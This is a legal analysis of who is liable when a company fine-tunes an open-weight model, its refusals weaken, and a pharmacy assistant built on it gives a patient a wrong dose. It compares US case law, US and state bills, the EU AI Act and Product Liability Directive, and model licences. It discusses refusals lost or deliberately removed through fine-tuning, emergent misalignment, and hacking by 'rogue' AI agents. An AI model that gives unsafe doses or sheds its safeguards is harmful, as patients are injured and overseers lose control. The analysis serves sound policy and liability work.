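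A would have a good answer in *Darsan v Guncalito Corp* (1989), another case about a grinder. The trial court had ruled out the alteration defence because the manufacturer sold the machine with a removable guard, but the New York Appellate Division disagreed. A removable guard therefore does not by itself defeat the defence, and editable weights probably don't either.

The exception fits better if A does more than publish the file. If A's documentation gave instructions for switching off refusals, a court could easily find that A encouraged their removal. Documentation that explains ordinary fine-tuning is a harder case, because A is encouraging fine-tuning, not the loss of refusals. That distinction matters less if fine-tuning regularly leads to the loss of refusals.

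A may be unable to use the defence at all if it hosts the fine-tuning. The rule in *Robinson* covers changes made after the product leaves the manufacturer's "possession and control". If B uploads its examples and A's computers do the training, the model has never left A's control. A could reply that B made the change in substance by choosing the examples, but that argument is much weaker than it would be for a model that B downloaded.

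### The base developer's best reply

A's best reply is that it doesn't matter whether A was surprised, because the refusal worked when A released the model and would have prevented the injury if B had left it in place. A should therefore put little effort into claiming that it was surprised.

The dissenting judge in *Hoover* made this argument. He pointed out that both sides agreed an intact shield would have prevented the accident, and that the farmer had ignored written warnings to keep it on. He argued that if the alteration rule protected only manufacturers whose designs were beyond criticism, it would protect nobody who needed it. He also suspected that the jury had blamed the companies because they had more money than the farmer. A jury might well be tempted to blame a large AI developer rather than a start-up for the same reason.

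A can also argue that B was better placed to prevent the harm, because B chose the data, knew that a pharmacy would use the model, and could test the result before selling it. A brief repair after fine-tuning can restore most of the lost refusals at trivial cost, which makes B look more at fault than the farmer with the $40 shield.

This reply seems right for most design claims over downloaded weights but less convincing on warnings. B may already have known that refusals can weaken, but under the Second Circuit's reasoning a useful warning would do more than mention the danger. A could tell fine-tuners which refusals proved fragile in its own tests, how to mix safety examples into their data, and which tests to rerun after fine-tuning. A small company could know about the general problem without knowing any of that.

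The patient would also have some help proving causation. Hobart objected that nobody had shown a warning would have changed anything. The Second Circuit replied that when a defendant's negligence tends to cause exactly the kind of injury that happened, the defendant has to produce evidence that the negligence made no difference in this case. A might be able to produce such evidence, for example messages showing that B's engineers had read the research and skipped the tests to save time.

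Where A puts the warning could also matter. In the Ohio case, Trojan had warned against modifications in an inspection report delivered with the loader to its first owner. Bettman doubted that this was a reasonable way to reach later owners, and thought the operator's manual would have been a better place. B may likewise start from someone else's derivative of A's model and never read A's original documentation.

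### What the bills would change

Several American bills would replace or supplement these judge-made rules with a statutory test for when a change shifts liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue, but will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its current term ends in January 2027. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a template bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote for state legislatures to adopt.

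State legislators introduced their own bills in early 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) have the same operative text. The Maryland General Assembly's House Bill 712, *Civil Actions* (2026), and the Vermont General Assembly's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), share much of their wording. The table compares these texts as introduced or published.

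| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute model bill | Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that counts | A deployer's deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design | A material change in capabilities, behaviour or risk that the developer could not reasonably foresee, and that is the proximate (legal) cause of the harm | A "material and substantial change", with no definition |
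| Ordinary fine-tuning | Rarely counts if the developer released the model for others to adapt | Never counts if it is "routine" | Unclear, but a use the developer intended does not count |
| Who must prove the change | Not stated | The base developer | Not stated |
| Effect on the base developer | No strict liability for harm that the change alone caused; negligence claims remain | No longer the manufacturer for that harm | Illinois and Vermont: no stated protection. Maryland: the deployer may be liable "in place of" the developer |
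| Basis of the claim against the developer | Negligence, broken promises about the product, or strict liability | The state's existing product liability law, with added factors | Lack of reasonable care |
| Shared liability | Joint and several, but only "for the portion of harm" each party caused | Joint and several for the harm, for each party whose conduct was a proximate cause | Joint and several, but only for a "portion of harm" |

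Under the AI LEAD bill, a developer that expected the change would lose the protection, whereas *Robinson* lets a manufacturer in New York keep it even if it knew its customer was cutting the gate. A change counts only if it meets both parts of the bill's definition. If A's licence forbids medical use but A knows that people will ignore the licence, the ban doesn't help A under this clause, because A has reasonably anticipated the change.

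The test concerns the change itself, not its consequences. If A expected B to fine-tune the model, the fine-tuning would not count as a substantial modification, even if A had no idea that it would make the model broadly misaligned.

The definition covers only changes by a deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system. B may not be a deployer, because it trains the model and hands it to the pharmacy. It seems more sensible to treat B as a developer in its own right, since that term includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system.

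If B is only a deployer and has neither substantially modified nor misused the model, a court must dismiss B from the case on request, provided A is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. The patient would then be left suing A over a refusal that B removed. The drafters seem to have had one developer and one deployer in mind, not a chain of three companies.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill is harder on the base developer. Its alteration defence excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Publishing weights enables almost any modification, including the deliberate removal of all refusals. Read literally, the clause therefore leaves developers of open models with almost no alteration defence.

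A court would still have to find the model defective under the state's existing tests, but the bill adds factors about lost safeguards. These include whether refusals were reasonably robust against removal through fine-tuning, whether the developer tested for such removal before releasing weights, and whether anyone tested the model again after fine-tuning it, which applies to B as much as to A.

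The burden of proof is probably the most important difference in practice. In New York, a manufacturer that wants to end a case before trial must first show that its product was safe when sold and that the later change caused the injury. The model bill would put a similar burden on the developer throughout the case. If there isn't enough evidence to decide what fine-tuning did to the model, A loses the defence.

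But the bill would cover only "frontier" models, which must be capable in at least two areas of human thinking and able to cause death or other serious harm if they ran without meaningful human control. It excludes models designed and used exclusively for one well-defined task in a constrained setting. A would certainly argue that a pharmacy assistant fits this description. The patient could answer that the assistant is still a general-purpose model underneath, since the bill defines models by what they can do. Many small open models would probably fall outside the bill anyway, and ordinary state law would apply to them.

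The state bills do not define "material and substantial change", so courts would have to decide what counts as one. A judge in Illinois could measure the change by the data, the weights or the model's behaviour, and reach a different answer about the same model each time. If A promotes its model as a base for specialised assistants, B can argue that fine-tuning was an intended use and therefore not a change.

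These bills also exclude any business with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users from the definition of a deployer. A fine-tuning start-up with fifteen staff would not be liable as a deployer, however much it changed the model. It could still count as a developer, because that definition has no minimum size and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system.

In Illinois and Vermont, a deployer could reduce what it owes by proving that a breach by the developer caused part of the harm. So if B is a deployer, it would have to gather evidence against A, rather than A against B as under the model bill. B would find this hard, because most of the records about the original training belong to A.

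The Vermont bill would also have courts presume that a product is not defective if the developer tested it thoroughly, addressed and disclosed foreseeable risks, and published a data sheet with its test results. Maryland's version is similar but shorter. A claimant could rebut the presumption. The presumption would give A a reason to test whether refusals survive fine-tuning, but only if courts treat such testing as part of good industry practice.

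The Illinois bills need redrafting because they join three grounds for suing a developer (design, warnings and broken promises about the product) with "and", whereas Vermont's list uses "or". A claimant in Illinois would apparently have to prove all three grounds.

California's Assembly Bill 316 has been in force since January 2026. It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Maryland's bill and the model bill contain similar rules. The California law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and someone else's fault. In California, therefore, neither A nor B could argue that the model acted autonomously, but each could still argue that the other was at fault.

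Senator Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026, and called for developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). By the next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would not help a patient given a wrong dose, because it covers only hacking.

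A separate Senate draft could matter more. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the final wording, it could displace bills like those in Illinois and Vermont. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

### The pharmacy case under each rule

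B wanted its assistant to answer the dosing questions that A's model had refused, because a pharmacy has little use for an assistant that won't discuss doses. B therefore looks more like the employer who cut the gate than the farmer with the broken shield.

**New York.** A should therefore defeat a claim that its refusals were too weak if B downloaded the weights. The patient has a better argument if A's weights already confused tablets with milligrams. In *Hoover*, the claimant argued that both a shield and the protruding nut and bolt behind it were defective, and the Court of Appeals found enough evidence for the jury to treat either as a defect. By analogy, A's refusal is the shield and the dosing confusion is the nut and bolt. The patient would need evidence of how A's model answers dosing questions when something bypasses its refusal.

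A claim that A failed to warn B could also go ahead, though perhaps not for much money. If a jury assigned A 5% of the liability, as Hobart was assigned, A's share of $1 million in damages would be $50,000.

In Ohio, the patient would have a better chance of getting a design claim against A to trial, because A could easily foresee that someone would train its model to answer medical questions. The patient would still need to show that a feasible design would have prevented the harm. B would be in a worse position than in many other places, because Ohio's Supreme Court has treated a company in the business of rebuilding products as a manufacturer, and fine-tuning models for sale looks very much like that.

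Under the AI LEAD Act, A probably could not call B's training a substantial modification, since A published the weights for people to adapt. Even without that defence, the patient must prove that A was careless or that the model was defective when A released it. The model refused at that point, but the patient could reply that it was unreasonably dangerous when fine-tuned, which was a foreseeable use.

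B would probably be liable as the developer of the assistant. Even a court that saw B only as a deployer could hold it liable as a developer if A had stated that the model was not for treating patients. A deployer is liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses a model contrary to its intended use, and B or the pharmacy may have done that. A's disclaimer may therefore do more to make others liable than to protect A.

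If the Future of Life Institute's bill covers this model, A would remain a manufacturer under it because B's training was routine. B would also be in the chain of liability, since the bill's definition of a distributor includes a company that fine-tunes models for resale. The court would look at whether A had tested how easily the model's refusals could be removed. A's main defence would be that its conduct was not a proximate cause of the injury.

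The two bills could differ even more on who pays than on who is at fault. Suppose a jury again assigns 30% to A, 60% to B and 10% to the pharmacy, and B is bankrupt. Under the model bill, the patient could collect the whole $1 million from A. Under the AI LEAD Act, A would owe $300,000 if courts read each party's "portion" literally. The Act also lets a claimant hold a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer, so the patient might be able to recover from the pharmacy instead of B. But it isn't clear that this rule applies when another developer, A, is in court and able to pay.

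Now suppose B's data contained only delivery times and insurance forms, and the refusal disappeared by accident. In New York, this would make the case more like *Hoover* and A easier to sue, because B would not have set out to remove a safeguard. Under the AI LEAD Act and the model bill, almost nothing would change, because both tests depend mainly on what A could expect, and A could expect either kind of training.

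## How does European Union law divide the duties?

In the European Union, AI companies' regulatory duties and their liability for injuries come from different laws. The AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer AI models and systems, and authorities can fine companies that neglect these duties. An injured person's right to compensation comes from the Product Liability Directive, which the EU has rewritten to cover software, and from each country's negligence law, not from the Act. Most fine-tuners will have no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but they can still be fully liable for an injury.

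### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most duties in the AI Act fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) is among the most advanced and therefore poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

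The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator for this is compute, the number of operations that training takes. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

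If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the European Commission (2025) substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold normally takes on duties only for its own modification. It must document what it changed and which data it added, but it does not have to reconstruct the base developer's work. If the original model has systemic risk, the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties for such models.

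These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Commission presents the one-third figure as the test itself in its published answers to common questions, while the guidelines call it only indicative. The difference could matter for someone who removes the refusals from a very capable model, which takes little compute but might significantly change the systemic risk.

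If B fine-tunes A's model on A's servers, A may legally count as the one modifying it. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be an important factor. If A does count as the modifier, its existing duties would continue, because further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, does not create a new model.

### The threshold in numbers

Suppose that A's model has 70 billion weights and that A trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The total is

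6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. B has 100,000 pharmacy conversations with an average length of 500 tokens, or 50 million tokens altogether. One pass of full fine-tuning takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is 100,000 times less than the threshold. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so B would have to train on a third as much text as A did. That is 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion conversations of this length.

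Using the fallback value would not change the result. A's model is below 10²⁵ operations, so unless the Commission has classed it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, B would use a threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations. That is about 1,600 times the compute B needs for its modification. But it is 63 times lower than the threshold B would face if it knew A's figure, so a company planning a very large modification has a good reason to ask for that figure.

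The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the criterion today. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and may change it as companies use more compute to modify models.

### Why compute is a poor measure of lost safety

Compute has some advantages as a legal test. A company can estimate it before training starts, and most of the duties it triggers concern documentation and copyright, where the amount of new data matters. The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models.

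However, the measure works badly for safety. Fine-tuning A's model on 100 harmless examples of 500 tokens each, which may be enough to damage its refusals, would take 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, 100 million times below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that runs of the same size can have very different results depending on the examples. Merging two models can also change behaviour, without any further training.

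Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* responds to the Commission's consultation draft, which already contained the one-third figure. It proposes keeping the one-third criterion and adding a second test. A company that modifies a model would also carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of whom the change could harm and how. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the company would become a provider, however little compute it used.

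The table compares how the two approaches would treat some common changes.

| Change | One-third compute criterion | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions, or a search tool | Not a provider, because there is no training | Usually not a provider, unless the change brings a major risk |
| Short fine-tuning on well-chosen data | Not a provider | Usually not a provider |
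| Short fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Not a provider | Provider |
| Reinforcement learning from ratings | Provider only if the run is enormous | Usually a provider |
| Changing the weights to remove refusals | Not a provider | Provider |

Hacker and Holweg also considered a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tuning as substantial unless thorough tests showed that the risks had not grown, but they concluded that it would overburden small companies. Their compromise is better than measuring compute alone at catching deliberate or careless changes, such as training a chatbot on hate speech.

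The scan is less reliable for accidental damage. If it concentrates on the training data, it would find nothing wrong with harmless instructions or with B's accurate pharmacy conversations. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, but their scan is meant to be cheaper than full testing. To find out whether the model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse, B would have to run at least a short test on the finished model.

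The scan should still flag B's assistant because of its purpose, since a wrong dose can kill. B would then become a provider, but under the current Act this would mostly mean more paperwork. The general-purpose rules do not require the provider of an ordinary model to check its answers about warfarin. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose an intermediate set of duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a model would have to evaluate the risks of the change before release, which would help the patient more than classifying B as a provider.

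### High-risk systems and the 2026 delay

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems are closer to what the pharmacy patient needs. A system is the model plus its interface and other software around it. High-risk systems include AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and certain AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The original list of those laws includes the one on medical devices, so an assistant that recommends doses could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside safety assessment. Its provider would then have to manage the risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

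Article 25 of the Act determines when someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system. There are three ways, according to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*:

- putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifying it
- changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The definition contains no compute threshold, so fine-tuning on 50 million tokens could count as a substantial modification.

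If B builds the complete assistant and sells it under its own name, B is the provider even without Article 25. The article matters more for the pharmacy, which may become a provider if it sets an ordinary office chatbot to answer dosing questions, because that changes the chatbot's purpose. If B delivers only the fine-tuned model and the pharmacy builds the chat window, the pharmacy may also be the provider of the system, although it knows far less about the model than B does.

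Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as datalawgy describes them, a company that offers a general chatbot cannot avoid the high-risk rules by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, 2026, amended the AI Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for sensitive purposes will apply from December 2, 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. If the assistant is high-risk because it is a medical device, B could therefore sell it throughout 2027 without meeting these rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026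 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

Publishing the weights openly reduces A's duties further. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it in any form, need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that an open release is already transparent, but B cannot learn from the weights what A tested or which problems it found. B may therefore have no right under the Act to the information it most needs.

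### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Article 4 lists software as a product, and the preamble extends this to AI systems and software running on remote servers. In Europe, the patient can therefore avoid most of the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a product.

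The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and "the mere source code of software", so A could still argue that a wrong dose is just information, or that a bare file of weights is not yet software. Neither argument looks strong. The model generates the dose by running, and under the preamble software can cause damage through its execution. The preamble also provides that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable.

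A directive takes effect through national law, and each member state must have its version in force by December 9, 2026. As of early December, no product falls under the new rules, so no court has been able to interpret them. If a country misses the deadline, the patient can't sue B under the directive, because directives bind states and not private companies. A court there would have to apply existing national law and interpret it as far as possible in line with the directive.

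Article 2 applies the new rules to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, while Article 21 keeps the old directive for earlier products. In the pharmacy case, if A published its model in 2025 and B launches the assistant in 2027, the old rules would probably govern the claim against A and the new rules the claim against B. The patient would have a much easier case against B, because the old rules left it uncertain whether software was a product.

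### Makers, component makers and modifiers

B will usually be liable as an ordinary manufacturer. Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product or markets one under their own name, which includes a company selling a pharmacy assistant. Under Article 8, B is liable for the assistant's defects even if they come from a component B built in, such as A's model.

Article 8 also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective, so A is liable for a faulty base model. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule that a supplier of a sound part may be liable for helping to integrate it into a bad design. But if A's engineers develop the assistant together with B, a court could treat A as one of the assistant's manufacturers.

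A third route covers people who change an existing product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law decides what is substantial. If it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4 when it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
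- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

As in some of the American bills, what the original developer foresaw matters. If A predicted in its risk assessment that companies would fine-tune the model to give medical advice, B's training might not be a substantial modification under this definition.

Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should instead use the AI Act's concept of substantial modification, so that anyone who becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. A single definition would be simpler, but if courts also adopted the Commission's one-third criterion, almost no fine-tuner would become a manufacturer in this way. The Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act, which is a good reason for courts not to adopt the criterion.

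B's liability could depend heavily on whether a court sees B as the maker of a new product or the modifier of A's. Under Article 11, a modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. B could try this defence if A's model already confused tablets with milligrams. But it is unclear what counts as a "part" of a language model, since full fine-tuning can change every weight and still leave a particular error untouched. The maker of a new product does not have this defence. A company that chooses a base model, trains it for a new purpose and sells the result as its own assistant seems closer to a maker than a modifier.

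### What can A prove to avoid liability?

Article 11 gives A several other defences, and A has to prove the facts behind them. Three are particularly relevant:

- The defect probably did not exist when A put its model on the market.
- The defect in the assistant is due to B's design, or to instructions that B gave A.
- The most advanced knowledge available at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect.

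The last defence depends on what was known in the field, so A can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence would be weak for a recent model with fragile refusals, given the research since 2023. Member states may also restrict it, within limits.

A loses the first defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within A's control. Control includes modifications that A carries out, authorises or consents to. Fine-tuning on A's servers would probably count, so A would struggle to use this defence in that case.

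It is less clear whether A also "authorises" modifications by publishing weights under a licence that lets anyone alter them. Read literally, the definition could make A liable for defects that strangers introduce. The preamble supports a narrower reading, since it provides that a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But a licence that expressly permits changes goes further than either. Courts will probably hesitate to hold A responsible for every derivative of its model, though the definition's wording gives the patient a serious argument.

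A's warning that the model is not for medical use would help A less than it would in America. A court must consider how A presented the model, but under the preamble a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The court must decide what safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account reasonably foreseeable use. That probably includes some care with doses if the model is general-purpose and people are known to ask it about medicines.

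### Evidence and presumptions

The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

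This duty covers only defendants. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only B may be unable to get A's training records. That is a reason to sue both companies at the start, even if the case against A looks weak.

Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
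- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the injury is of a kind it typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

An instruction to take five times the prescribed dose could well be an obvious malfunction, for which the European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. But the malfunction shows only that B's assistant was defective, not that A's model was. The presumption about safety rules could help the injured person against B if the assistant was a high-risk system, but the AI Act's requirements have been postponed, so B may not have broken any of them yet.

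Another presumption applies if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure. The patient then needs to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. Hacker and Holweg call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof, although the preamble describes it as a way to avoid a reversal. The preamble's description is more accurate, because the patient must still produce enough evidence to make the claim likely. In a claim against A, that would usually require some evidence about the base model.

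### Open-source models and the limits of the directive

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If A is a university laboratory that publishes a model for research, the patient can't use the directive against A. If B builds that model into a commercial product, B is still liable for any fault in the model.

The position is less clear if A is a company that gives its weights away. Supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity, and supplying software in exchange for personal data normally is. The preamble does not settle whether the supply is commercial if A only hopes it will help sell more cloud computing. It also describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, while many "open" models come with weights but without the code or data used to train them. A company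 could therefore qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, which expressly covers weights, and still be liable under the directive.

Article 6 covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The patient can recover medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough on their own for a claim. If a fine-tuned insurance chatbot wrongly refuses someone cover, that person would have to rely on other laws.

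### The pharmacy case in Europe

Both companies are liable if A's model already confused tablets with milligrams, assuming the new rules cover both products and A supplied the model commercially. Their liability is joint and several under Article 12, and national law determines how they share the cost. A contract between A and B can't reduce what the patient receives.

Suppose that B's training made A's model stop refusing to give doses. B is liable. A will argue that its model was safe at release and that B designed the assistant to answer such questions. This defence should usually succeed if B downloaded the weights. The patient can reply that fine-tuning is a foreseeable use and that the public is entitled to expect refusals to keep working afterwards. The directive doesn't require the patient to propose a better design, but a court would surely want to know whether A could have made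 the refusals harder to remove, and there is still little evidence that this is possible.

When the error arises only from combining A's model with B's accurate conversations, B is liable either way, and A's liability depends mainly on how it supplied the model. If B downloaded a sound model, A supplied no defective component and should not be liable. If the training ran on A's servers, A arguably manufactured the defective derivative model, and its best defence would be that B's data amounted to instructions.

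The pharmacy could also be liable. If it puts its own name on the assistant, it may count as a manufacturer, because the directive includes companies that present themselves as one. Otherwise the patient would have to show that the pharmacy was negligent under national law. The pharmacy's failure to have a pharmacist check the answers would not reduce A's or B's liability to the patient, because Article 13 rules out reductions based on the acts or omissions of third parties.

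### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Claims outside the Product Liability Directive depend on national law, which usually requires the claimant to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's requirements when deciding how careful a company should have been. In Germany, people can also claim damages when someone breaks a law that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act such a law.

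In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. A similar duty would be realistic for a company that hosts a fine-tuned model, but much less so for a developer that has published the model's weights.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims like these easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal potentially "hasty and ill-conceived", because an individual may find it impossible to prove fault when several companies have shaped a model. In the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

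The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal four days later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended its decision.

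Kokalari's argument does not resolve the complaint, because the AI Act does not provide compensation. Citing the Product Liability Directive would have been a better reply, at least for physical injuries. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay compensation. The directive will soon treat software in much the same way, so the pharmacy patient needs a new law less than someone who suffers discrimination or a financial loss.

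Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. This would fill a gap, since Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A company whose unreleased model damages someone else's computers during a test could use that defence.

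## What can licences and contracts shift?

A clause in a base developer's licence can't stop an injured patient from suing the developer, because the patient never agreed to the licence. Even if the clause makes the licensee responsible for everything that goes wrong, the patient can still collect from the developer. The clause only affects whether the developer can recover that money from the licensee. Some of the American bills would void such clauses.

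### What the licences contain

Most developers that publish weights attach standard terms, which anyone who uses the model accepts. NVIDIA (2026) released its Open Model Agreement in April. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* contains the separate licence the company wrote for its largest model. Mistral used Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*.

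The table compares the three licences. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for claims that outsiders bring against them.

| | NVIDIA | Moonshot AI | Mistral Large 3 (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Developer's liability to the fine-tuner | None, unless the law requires it | None | None, unless the law requires it |
| Indemnity from the fine-tuner | For outsiders' claims over its use of the model, derivatives or outputs | None | Only for warranties or extra liability that it chooses to offer its own customers |
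| Limits on use | Trade and export law | Applicable law; large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | None |
| Naming and notices | Pass on the licence and notices | Display "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Pass on the licence and notices; mark changed files |
| Warning that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour | None | None | None |

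Meta's terms resemble NVIDIA's. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* provides the model "as is" and makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether a use is appropriate. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes an indemnity in the Llama licence that is almost identical to NVIDIA's.

Moonshot AI has tightened its licence terms. The licence for its previous model, K2, added only the display requirement to a standard open-source licence (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The new condition for hosting businesses protects Moonshot's revenue. Neither condition deals with the safety of derivative models.

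### Licences that protect safeguards

A licence can also discourage fine-tuners from removing or weakening a model's safeguards. Under NVIDIA's October 2025 licence, a fine-tuner's rights end automatically if it disables or weakens a "safety guardrail" in the model without adding a similar one suited to its own use. The April 2026 agreement has no such clause.

The older clause doesn't require intent. If a trained refusal counts as a guardrail, a company that weakens one by training on insurance forms could lose its licence, perhaps without either side noticing. But it is unclear whether a refusal counts. The clause lists guardrails next to encryption and authentication, which are mechanisms separate from the model, whereas a refusal is a tendency stored throughout the model's weights.

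Ending the licence might let NVIDIA stop B from selling its assistant, but it would not compensate the patient. The clause could still help NVIDIA keep the alteration defence in New York, because a developer that forbids removing refusals can more easily deny having encouraged it.

European law gives base developers a different reason to add conditions. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, interprets the Commission's guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible for a model that someone else fine-tunes below the compute threshold. Yet the AI Act does not require the fine-tuner to tell the provider what it changed. Orrick therefore suggests that providers require fine-tuners to report their modifications, allow audits, and reimburse the provider for any resulting fines.

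Such terms could make A lose the Act's exemption for open-source models, which applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions on especially risky uses, but a duty to report every fine-tuning run would be harder to justify as such a restriction. Audits could also increase A's exposure to liability in America, since A would learn more about the dangers of B's product and might end up helping to design it.

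### What hosted services check

A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect a customer's data and refuse the job. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for customers who fine-tune GPT-4 and GPT-4o models on its cloud. Microsoft first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds.

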